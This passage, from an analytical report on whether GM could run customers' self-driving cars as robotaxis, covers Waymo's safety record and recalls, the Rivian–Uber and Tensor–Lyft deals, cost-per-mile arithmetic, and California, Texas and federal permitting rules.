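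The cost of this help depends on how often the cars need it. Waymo was driving roughly 500,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. If a car needed one minute of help every 100 miles, three or four people on duty at any time could provide it, with more at busy times. If it needed a minute of help every mile, Waymo would need about 350. The same calculation for 700,000 privately owned GM cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, gives about 160 people in the first case and 16,000 in the second. Remote assistance for a huge fleet of private cars is therefore affordable only once the software is very good.

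Physical help is harder to spread over a whole country. When a Waymo car has a flat tyre or a crash, someone has to fetch it, and the people who look after Waymo's cars are never very far away. A GM car on an errand could break down anywhere in the country. GM could use ordinary breakdown services, but their drivers would have to know how to move a car with nobody in it.

Waymo's cars are electric, and they drive themselves to a depot to charge. Staff there can also clean the cabins and sensors. A private owner would plug in and clean her own car, which would save GM money, although she might not keep it clean enough for taxi passengers.

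Police and fire crews also need someone to talk to when a car has no driver. New California rules require driverless companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and to clear cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. To meet those limits, a company needs trained staff on duty whenever its cars are on the road.

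### The safety record

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The human benchmark is the number of crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance. To estimate it, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are missing from police records. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

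On this measure, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for the benchmark, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type. The intervals below are calculated from its crash counts and leave out any error in the benchmark, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider.

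| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99.7% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
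| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 85% | 56–97% |

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is largest in crashes that people cause by running a light, misjudging a gap or leaving the road. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, probably because even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Some of those crashes may also happen because a Waymo car brakes unexpectedly, but the totals don't show how many.

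*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports part of this pattern without using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from every company that reports to NHTSA with the mix among human drivers, and its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. It can't show how often either group crashes.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but the law requires it to report these crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the data that others need to repeat its calculations. Insurance claims also support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re produced that comparison with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

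Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. The insurance study partly addresses this, because the reductions were still 86% and 90% against human drivers in recent models. Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers, so Waymo can't be compared with them, though that is the comparison a careful Cadillac owner would most want.

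Without the 32% adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Critics can also point out that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and a Waymo car's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

Despite these objections, the evidence still supports a large reduction in injuries on city streets, but the objections limit where that result applies. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. GM can therefore learn little from it about how an Escalade would perform on a Michigan highway in January.

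### Closed lanes, school buses and floods

Waymo's recent recalls mostly concern mistakes that have injured few people, so they barely affect the injury figures. In November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways, according to James (2025), *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*. In May 2026 it suspended freeway rides because its cars were handling construction zones badly, according to SFist (2026). In June it recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into active work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

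Waymo later resumed the service, but the problem came back. Potter writes that on 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although it still tests there with an employee at the wheel. It filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on the fix the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,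 Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after one of its cars crashed at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had been following the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

Waymo's earlier fix for cars that passed stopped school buses may not have worked. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA is now examining 2,895 vehicles. The agency and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. In May, Waymo paused its service in four southern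 cities during extreme weather, shortly after issuing a recall because cars were driving into floodwater.

A car can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally, because most of these passes hurt nobody. But each one puts children at risk, and a human driver who kept doing it would lose her licence.

The freeway incidents matter most for GM. The owner of an eyes-off GM car could take over at a construction zone and steer around the cones, but only if the car recognises the closure first. Waymo's cars drove past the signs, and a GM car that made the same mistake would keep going without alerting its owner, who might be answering email.

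### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Deaths are so rare that a company needs a huge number of miles to show how often its cars cause them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock set out the arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* (2016), for the research organisation RAND. If a car causes *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A company whose cars have driven *n* miles without a death can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

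Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do better, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. GM's test vehicles covered five million miles in eight months, and at that pace they would take about 37 years to drive that far. Waymo would take about a year and a half at its spring 2026 pace.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the target, but they aren't proof. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The formula also assumes that the same system drove every mile, but Waymo's software and cars have changed over that distance.

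Less severe crashes are easier to study because they are more common. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without an injury crash could show that a new driverless car does better. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 14 million miles without one. GM could drive 800,000 miles with a modest fleet once it had a car that didn't need anyone ready to take over.

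GM can't show that its cars are safe without a driver by using the 1.2 billion miles its customers have driven with Super Cruise. If nobody had died in those miles, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a quarter of the human rate. But that limit would apply to the car and its driver together. Nobody knows what percentage of the car's potential fatal crashes drivers prevent. If it is 99%, only one in a hundred appears in the record, and the 1.2 billion miles provide as much evidence as 12 million driverless miles. If it is 99.9%, they provide as much as 1.2 million.

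California collects records from companies that test automated cars, showing when safety drivers took over. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that these companies drove more than nine million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo excludes supervised miles from its safety comparison.

### Waymo's plans for private cars

Waymo is also interested in cars that people own, though it has achieved much less there than GM. It reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota in April 2025. On 30 October 2026 the companies announced a fleet of robotaxis based on the bZ4X, an electric Toyota SUV. Testing will begin in Japan in 2027, and Britain and other Waymo markets will follow in later years. Toyota will build the cars and fit Waymo's equipment in the same factory (Toyota, 2026).

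The two companies said only that they would "continue to explore" the technology for personally owned Toyotas, and named no model, price or date. So although the taxi part of the partnership has a factory, the part that resembles GM's plan is still under discussion.

A private car with Waymo's system would suit a buyer who rarely leaves Phoenix. Someone who travels to another state for the holidays would have to drive most of the way, at least until Waymo covered far more roads and returned to freeways. The owner would also have to pay for the sensors. A robotaxi can spread their cost over more than twenty rides a day, but a private car is parked most of the day.

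If the two approaches do converge, Waymo will bring to private cars software that has already driven without anyone at the wheel, along with the staff and procedures that such cars need. It will lack factories, dealers and coverage of the long roads between cities. GM has factories and dealers, and Super Cruise already works on many of those roads. But GM lacks a system that can drive city streets without a person ready to take over, and it closed the company that had employed people to support one.

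Waymo can contract with other companies for some of what it lacks, as it is doing with Toyota. GM could also hire a company to clean its cars or advise them remotely, or license another company's driving software. But if GM wants to use its own software, GM itself would have to collect evidence that the software is safe without a driver by running its own cars empty, which is the last step in its current plan.

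## Who would own the cars: Rivian and Uber, Tensor and Lyft

Even if a car can drive with nobody aboard, someone has to buy it, insure it, clean it and find it passengers. Two recent plans divide this work differently, though both start with a car designed for private buyers. In the first, the ride-hailing company Uber will buy driverless versions of an electric SUV from the American carmaker Rivian. In the second, owners of a car made by the startup Tensor will let it carry passengers for Lyft, Uber's main American rival, when they aren't using it. Neither plan appears to have produced a paid driverless ride by early December 2026, so the evidence is limited to contracts, announcements and calculations.

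### What Uber has agreed to buy

In March 2026 Uber and Rivian announced that Uber would invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian and that the two companies might put up to 50,000 driverless R2s on the road. The R2, Rivian's new consumer SUV, starts at about $58,000, according to Engadget's *Rivian will provide 50,000 robotaxis to Uber*.

Rivian's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, includes the contracts behind the announcement. Boardroom Alpha, which republishes company filings, also carries the main agreement. Rivian blacked out many of the terms, but the rest show how much depends on software that it has yet to finish:

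| Part of the deal | Size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase of Rivian shares | $300 million | Regulatory approval and other routine conditions |
| Four later purchases of shares | $950 million in all | Milestones, some of which require "proven autonomy quality" |
| R2s that Rivian can convert to robotaxis later | Blacked out | A milestone, also blacked out |
| First phase of robotaxis | 10,000 cars | A milestone, and seven exceptions that are blacked out |
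| Second phase of robotaxis | At least 40,000 cars | Agreement on a price before a deadline |
| Service in San Francisco and Miami | From 2028 | The companies' plan |
| Service in 25 cities | By the end of 2031 | Rivian meeting all the milestones |

Only the first $300 million was close to certain when the companies signed. The contract calls the first 10,000 cars a guarantee, but Uber doesn't have to buy them until Rivian has met the milestone, and outsiders can't tell how easily the exceptions would free Uber from that commitment. The companies' announcement calls the second phase an option, and it can lapse if they don't agree on a price.

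In November, Tessier (2026) reported in *Rivian : 250 M$ d'Uber attendus et un R2 qui décolle* that Rivian was confident of receiving $250 million from Uber by the end of the year, presumably for reaching one of the milestones. Rivian had also just delivered a record 19,248 vehicles, probably in a single quarter, with the R2 leading the growth. The company can evidently build the car, but its self-driving system remains uncertain.

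Mathews (2026), in *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again*, points out that the filings describe a driverless system Rivian "intends to develop". Rivian also told investors that it no longer expected to reach its 2027 profit target because it would spend more on autonomy. Mathews suggests that Rivian may in effect be using Uber's cash and orders to pay for that work.

This is some evidence against Anderson's idea that private buyers can pay for most of the development. Rivian sells cars to private buyers and plans to offer them automated driving, yet it went to a taxi company for money. But Rivian is far smaller than GM, which can afford to wait longer for its customers to cover the development costs.

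### Who would own and run the Rivians

Uber may buy the cars itself, or a fleet operator working for it may buy or lease them. The companies will settle this separately for each city.

The contracts divide the work of running the cars between Uber and Rivian. Uber employs or hires the remote staff who monitor the cars, gets the permits for the ride service and sets the fares. Rivian must update the driving software and get the permits for it. If a radar fails, Uber or its fleet operator replaces it with a part supplied by Rivian, under Rivian's warranty if it applies. If a fault affects every car, Rivian is responsible for the recall repairs. Both companies carry insurance. Rivian will do some jobs at first and hand them to Uber later, but the list of those jobs is blacked out.

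Uber will pay for each car and then a recurring fee for the software that drives it. The size of the fee is blacked out too. This arrangement lets a carmaker keep earning from a robotaxi after selling it, without running a depot.

This is a big change for Uber, whose chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had insisted for years that it was a marketplace and did not own cars. Mathews writes that Uber will now bear the risk that the cars lose value or stand idle, and some of the risk that they perform badly. Uber has faced that last risk before, when one of its own test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Two years later, it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Anderson co-founded.

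Uber is further along with a similar plan. In 2025 it agreed to buy up to 20,000 cars from the carmaker Lucid, with driving software from Nuro. Uber and Lucid began testing the cars without drivers in San Francisco in November 2026 but had not yet opened them to the public, according to Moon (2026) in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*.

An R2 from a showroom will lack equipment it would need to work as a robotaxi. Rivian has to add what the contract calls "Robotaxi Upfits", which include the driverless hardware and other items that are blacked out. Consumer R2s are due to get a new set of 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar from late 2026, but sales began in the spring, so the earliest buyers presumably went without the new sensors. GM's 2028 cars could also lack hardware they would need to work as robotaxis.

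### Tensor's car and what has arrived

Tensor used to be called AutoX, and the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast is its manufacturing partner, according to Road to Autonomy's *Tensor Gets Lyft-Ready*. As AutoX, it tested robotaxis and in 2020 received California's second permit to test passenger cars without a driver. It now wants to sell a driverless car to private owners, who will also be able to drive it themselves.

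In October, Lyft (2025) announced that Tensor's Robocar would be "Lyft-ready". Owners could put it to work on Lyft's network as soon as they bought it, in any city where both Lyft and Tensor's driverless system were available. Jeremy Bird, a Lyft executive, said that time was one of the last barriers to earning money from rides, because the driver has to be in the car. Most Lyft drivers already supply their own cars, so in one sense the plan is Lyft's existing business without the driver.

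Lyft was cautious about commitments in the announcement, calling the partnership "planned". It said it had reserved hundreds of Robocars to buy for its own fleet through affiliates. Flexdrive, a Lyft subsidiary that manages 15,000 rental and ride-hailing vehicles, might eventually clean, charge and repair owners' cars. Tensor was to deliver its first cars by the end of 2026, and Lyft hoped to launch them in the first city in 2027.

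In August 2026 Tensor was still promising to deliver cars to owners that year, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня*. By early December it does not appear to have announced a delivery. It may still meet its deadline, and a first delivery might have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign yet that any private owner has a Robocar or is earning fares with one. Tesla's owners are also still waiting, ten years after they heard a similar promise.

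Tensor's car is also very expensive to build. It has 37 cameras, 11 radars, five lidars and eight NVIDIA Thor processors, a type GM also plans to use. EVwire puts the price at $100,000 to $200,000 and questions how well such cars will do as taxis, particularly if individuals own them.

### What a ride costs

Fares have to cover the miles a taxi drives empty as well as those it drives with a passenger. The cost of each paid mile is therefore:

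cost per paid mile = (fixed yearly cost ÷ yearly miles + running cost per mile) ÷ share of miles with a passenger

Fixed costs, such as insurance and a parking space, are much the same however far the car drives. Running costs, such as electricity and tyres, rise with every mile.

Suppose a fleet car has fixed costs of $30,000 a year, drives 50,000 miles a year, costs another 50 cents a mile to run, and carries a passenger for 55% of the distance. Each mile costs $0.60 in fixed costs plus $0.50 in running costs, or $1.10, so each paid mile costs $1.10 ÷ 0.55 = $2.00. A five-mile ride would cost the company $10 to provide.

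Waymo's record suggests that two of the assumptions are reasonable. In the spring of 2026, its roughly 4,000 cars drove 500,000 miles a day. That is about 45,000 miles a year each, which would raise the cost slightly, to $2.12. Its California cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the assumed 55% may be a little generous.

If a $58,000 R2 lasts five years as a taxi and is then worth nothing, the car accounts for $11,600 of the $30,000 a year. The other $18,400 has to cover the robotaxi equipment, insurance, the depot, the staff and Rivian's software fee. Neither Uber nor Rivian has published those costs.

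An owner might let her car drive 10,000 taxi miles a year. She would have bought the car anyway, so only the extra she pays for insurance, cleaning and fees counts. If that extra is $6,000 a year, and the running cost and the share of paid miles stay the same, the cost per paid mile is ($6,000 ÷ 10,000 + $0.50) ÷ 0.55, which is also $2.00.

On these assumptions, neither kind of ownership is naturally cheaper. The result depends heavily on how far the car drives, as the table shows. It keeps the running cost at 50 cents and the paid share at 55%:

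| Car | Fixed cost a year | Taxi miles a year | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet car | $30,000 | 50,000 | $2.00 |
| Fleet car needed only at busy times | $30,000 | 15,000 | $4.55 |
| Owner's car | $6,000 | 5,000 | $3.09 |
| Owner's car | $6,000 | 10,000 | $2.00 |
| Owner's car | $6,000 | 20,000 | $1.45 |

The table exaggerates the differences a little, because a car that carries fewer people needs less cleaning and may cost less to insure.

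For a busy fleet, the price of the car matters less than the share of its miles that are paid. An extra $10,000 on the price, spread over five years, adds about 7 cents to the cost of each paid mile, while raising the share of paid miles from 55% to 65% saves about 31 cents. GM's experience is in building cars, but a company that is good at matching cars with passengers could beat one that builds them more cheaply.

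### When owners' cars would help

Owners' cars would be most useful at busy times. A company that buys enough cars for Friday evening will have many of them parked on Tuesday morning, and a fleet car that works only at busy times costs more than twice as much as one that works all day, according to the table. If enough owners were willing to send their cars out on Friday evening, the company could own a smaller fleet and keep it busy all week. Uber and Lyft now use human drivers to meet the extra demand, and private robotaxis would have to be cheaper or more reliable than those drivers.

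Owners would also offset some of the cost of a car that stands idle most of the day. Earning even a few thousand dollars a year would make the car easier to afford, which could help a carmaker sell more.

But the car is only partly "already paid for", because taxi miles wear it out sooner and lower its resale value. If a $58,000 car lasts 250,000 miles, each mile driven uses up about 23 cents of its value, which raises the owner's cost from $2.00 to $2.42 per paid mile. That increase is probably too high for a car that loses value mostly with age, but taxi miles still add some cost.

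If riders pay $2.50 a mile, the 5,500 paid miles among the owner's 10,000 taxi miles bring in $13,750. That leaves her $2,750 a year before wear and about $430 after it, and cleaning one badly stained seat could use up most of the $430. For a $150,000 car, in the middle of EVwire's range for Tensor, the same calculation gives a loss of $3,250. Tensor's owners would need to charge much higher fares, and Lyft intends to offer the car as a premium ride.

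Cleaning is harder to arrange for one car in a driveway than for a hundred in a depot. Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Waymo's cars depend on paid workers, including some former Lyft drivers, to clean and service them. Tensor's car is supposed to clean its own sensors, but someone still has to remove what passengers leave inside. If the car goes to a Flexdrive depot after every shift, the owner gets a clean car back, but she pays for the work and for more empty miles. Her ordinary insurance may not cover paying passengers, and Lyft's announcement did not say who would insure the cars.

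Many owners also need their cars during rush hour, when commuters most want taxis. The woman who commutes from Ann Arbor to Detroit arrives downtown at nine and leaves at five, so she uses her car during both rush hours. It could take fares in between without a long empty trip first, but if it accepted a ride to the airport at a quarter to five, she would have to wait for it to return.

She could offer the car on Friday evening instead, when she is at home. If it drives 150 miles in Detroit, with a passenger for 55% of them, the 80 empty miles there and back reduce the evening's share of paid miles to 36%. That raises the cost to about $3.07 per paid mile, before wear. The car would do better carrying passengers in Ann Arbor, if the service operates there.

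At 10,000 taxi miles each, five owners' cars would be needed to replace one fleet car. That means five sets of sensors to maintain and five owners who might change their minds. A ride-hailing company could supplement its fleet with such cars, but relying on them for its basic service would be risky. Lyft seems to take a similar view, since it plans to buy its own Robocars as well as sign up owners.

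### Which arrangement would suit GM

GM could sell cars to a fleet, as Rivian plans to do. This fits what Barra has said about GM's business, because Uber or a similar company would pay for the cars, depots and cleaners that GM didn't want to pay for at Cruise. GM would build and sell cars and provide parts, as it does now. It could also charge a yearly software fee, as it does with Super Cruise.

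The buyer does not have to be a ride-hailing company. In a separate plan for driverless shuttles, Lyft said that a financing company related to the shuttles' maker, Benteler, would own the vehicles and that Lyft would find the passengers. If investors were willing to own robotaxis this way, GM could sell to them and a ride-hailing company could find the passengers.

Fleet sales would also let GM begin cautiously. Rivian's contract allows for employees in the cars as well as remote staff, and Uber has agreed to take some R2s before they become robotaxis. A partner could run a few dozen GM cars in one city with safety drivers, and remove the drivers when the software was ready. To show that its driverless cars do better than human drivers, GM would need them to cover 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Sixteen cars could cover that distance in a year if each drove 50,000 miles. GM would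 have that evidence before any customer's car drove with no one inside.

A deal like Rivian's with Uber would have drawbacks for GM. Ten thousand cars at the R2's starting price would bring in $580 million before the robotaxi equipment and software fees, and 50,000 would bring in $2.9 billion, spread over several years. GM once expected Cruise to earn $50 billion a year. Uber would also keep the relationship with the passenger and the power to set fares, and it might ask for exclusivity. Rivian has agreed not to sell its driverless cars to Uber's direct competitors for a period that is redacted in the filing, and Uber has the right to launch first in each new city. The published text doesn't make clear whether an ordinary Rivian owner could take fares for Lyft. GM needs Uber's money less than Rivian does, so it could probably negotiate better terms.

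GM would also have to bring eyes-off driving to models cheaper than the Escalade IQ before it had much to offer a taxi fleet. The Escalade's price would add to the cost of every ride.

A carmaker can sell robotaxis without its own driving software. Lucid is to supply at least 25,000 cars to Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, which has chosen NVIDIA's software to drive them, according to Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. The work will start with data collection in Madrid in 2027. GM could make a deal like this sooner than one that relied on its own system, but it would not support Anderson's claim, which was about GM's system.

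Letting owners' cars take fares is closer to what Anderson described, and it would require even less capital from GM. But it would be harder to start with, because GM's customers live all over the country, many of them far from any depot. Adding owners' cars would be easier in a city where a partner already ran a GM fleet. If a partner ran one in Detroit, an owner there could offer her car on the night of a big game, and the partner could clean it at its depot before sending it home.

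## Legal permission to carry passengers without a driver

Someone would need legal permission to operate an owner's car as a robotaxi. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may charge for rides.

The California DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. In its *Order to Adopt*, the rules for cars in public use cover automation Levels 3 to 5, so GM needs a permit for its eyes-off system but not for Super Cruise. Suppose the commuter in Los Angeles buys an Escalade IQ in 2028 and these rules are still in force.

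### The owner aboard and looking away

GM has to obtain a deployment permit for the car, because the commuter can't apply for one. GM must first test the system for at least 50,000 automated miles on public roads, across its whole operating domain, with a test driver at the wheel. GM's test vehicles together drive that far across the country in about two and a half days, though presumably only miles driven by the software in California would count. A test of 50,000 miles is far too short to show by itself that the system drives more safely than people.

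The safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. GM has to address broken parts, dangerous mistakes by equipment that is working as designed, the special risks of machine learning, hacking, and day-to-day operation. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information. In 2025, 31 companies were testing in California with drivers and six without, but only three had permission to deploy, according to the California DMV.

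The commuter needs no remote support because she takes over if the system can't keep driving. But she must accept an agreement explaining the system's limits, and GM must keep the car from driving itself until she installs any available safety and map updates. If the DMV suspended GM's permit, as it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, she and every other affected owner would lose eyes-off driving.

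GM must show that it can pay claims for crashes its cars cause, in addition to the owner's insurance. A court would still decide who was at fault, under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. The claim against GM would be strong if the system misjudged a gap, but the commuter might share the blame if she ignored a request to take over.

GM also has to describe its own and the owner's responsibilities in the manual, and the two may well disagree about neglected sensors or missed repairs. In *DMV Overreached* (2017), the campaign group Consumer Watchdog accused the DMV of acting on GM's behalf in an earlier proposal that would have weakened manufacturers' responsibility for crashes. Mercedes promised to accept liability while its system is driving, but GM does not appear to have done so.

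### A problem with the Escalade's weight

GM may have trouble getting even this first permit. iSeeCars lists the current Escalade IQ's weight rating, the most it may weigh when loaded, as 10,500 pounds. Until April 2026, California barred all self-driving vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. It lifted the ban to allow driverless freight, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, but kept limits on carrying people.

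The scope of those limits is unclear. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a ban on passengers in any self-driving vehicle of that weight, with a few exceptions, such as small buses run with public bodies or universities. But the rule itself, in the testing half of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, covers only heavy vehicles used mainly to carry property, and an Escalade is not one of these.

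On the broader reading, the commuter could let the car drive itself when she was alone, since a person ready to take over does not count as a passenger, but not when her children were in the back. GM probably has the better argument, because the DMV is very unlikely to have intended this result and courts usually start from a rule's wording.

GM could also lower the rating to 10,000 pounds, but the current car weighs 9,127 pounds empty. That would leave 873 pounds for people and luggage, enough for roughly five adults in an SUV with seven seats.

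### The car alone on an errand

GM would have to amend its permit before sending the car out empty. California requires a new application when a manufacturer changes the automation level, the type of road, the area or the model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. GM would need an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles.

A newcomer applying for a driverless permit must drive 50,000 miles under a driverless testing permit. A manufacturer amending an existing permit may test under either a driverless testing permit or one that requires a driver. As the rules are written, having an eyes-off permit would halve GM's minimum mileage and might let it drive all of those miles with someone at the wheel. The DMV could still refuse the amendment if it found the evidence insufficient.

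GM would also need a communication link to remote staff, constant monitoring of the car and the link, and a backup network. It would have to explain who does what when a car gets stuck. The new 30-second limit for answering emergency crews applies only to driverless cars rated below 10,001 pounds, so it would not cover the current Escalade. This also suggests that the DMV expected heavy driverless vehicles to carry freight.

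The errand needs no permission from the CPUC, because nobody is paying to ride. It is less clear who would be responsible for the car, and nobody yet sells one that would force a court to decide. California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of a self-driving car with an empty driver's seat as the person who switches the system on, so the commuter could be the car's legal operator while sitting at her desk ten miles away. Yet if the car ran a red light, the police could send a notice of noncompliance to GM, which would have 72 hours to pass it to the DMV.

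### The car carrying a paying stranger

For paid rides, GM would have to describe the new use and the expected fleet size in its safety case, and passengers would need a way to talk to remote staff. GM couldn't charge for rides during testing, because California forbids fares in test cars.

The company running the service would then need a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds, and separate approval for driverless service, both from the CPUC. It would apply for the driverless approval with a formal request called a Tier 3 advice letter, which staff review before the commissioners vote, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Even changes to an established service can take months to approve. Waymo submitted one such filing on 28 January 2026, added to it in May and received approval on 14 August, according to the CPUC (2026).

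The limousine permit alone does not allow driverless rides. Tesla has one for its Bay Area service, where employees sit at the wheel, and a CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", Electrek (2026) reported. GM or a partner could start the same way but would still need the driverless approvals afterwards.

These rules are poorly suited to privately owned cars. The carrier must own or lease every car it uses, and each car in a full driverless service needs commercial registration. The commuter might be able to lease her Escalade to a ride-hailing company for Friday evening, but she would probably have to register it as a commercial vehicle first.

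In September 2026 a commissioner proposed letting staff approve some exceptions, including for cars that belong to a carrier's parent company. This could help a GM subsidiary but not a private owner. The proposal could not take effect before the commissioners voted on it, on 8 October at the earliest. The CPUC (2025) has included personally owned cars in its current rulemaking, so it may have rules for them by 2028.

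Insurance is another obstacle. California requires car owners to carry only $30,000 of injury coverage per person and $60,000 per crash, and personal policies commonly exclude paying passengers. GM's insurance would pay if its car caused a crash, but not necessarily if a seat belt failed because the owner hadn't replaced it. The ride-hailing company would need a policy that covered the car from when it left the owner's home until it returned, including the miles it drove empty. Otherwise the owner's insurer, GM's and the ride-hailing company's could each argue that another should pay.

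Under the DMV's definitions, a passenger does not become the operator by summoning the car or entering a destination. The operator would presumably be the company that dispatched the car. If the owner released the car through an app, though, an injured person might try to sue her too.

### Texas and Washington, D.C.

Texas requires much less than California. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to carry people or goods commercially without a driver. The company mostly certifies its own cars, stating for example that they can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. Ride-hailing companies also need a state licence, but Texas has no minimum test mileage like California's, and it bars cities from adding their own rules. A trip to collect an owner's groceries is probably not commercial, so it might not need authorisation.

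Some states with light rules on driverless vehicles may tighten them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have met public wariness, pushback and lawsuits as states write rules for them.

In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow driverless service failed in committee in November 2026 amid questions about jobs and safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Its sponsor had already tightened the bill to limit each operator to 200 vehicles, give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, and let the city decide how many cars each remote worker could handle (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). If a similar cap counted customers' own cars, GM could not use its large customer base to build a large taxi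 service.

Illinois is at an earlier stage. Its lawmakers may return to a bill on testing self-driving vehicles and studying their use in public transport (Malevska, 2026, *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*).

### What Washington regulates

The federal government regulates how cars are built, while states generally license drivers and taxi services. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A car that doesn't comply needs an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. According to NHTSA, GM applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, the driverless shuttle it planned for Cruise.

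An Escalade that keeps its steering wheel and pedals would not need an exemption from rules that require them. The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The change would help companies that build cars only as robotaxis far more than it would help GM.

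The existing standards barely cover how well software drives. The Trump administration is developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If those requirements covered private cars and taxis, GM could meet them once for both.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies whether companies or their customers own the cars. California requires copies of the reports for crashes in the state and will continue to do so even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

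Congress does not appear to have passed a national law on self-driving cars by early December 2026. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. A 2026 House bill with the same name would require makers to prepare a safety case, allow far more exemptions, and limit states' power to regulate how the cars perform. The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill introduced in May, offered another possible way to pass such rules. It is a five-year plan for roads, bridges, transit and rail, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

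### Which approvals GM could reuse

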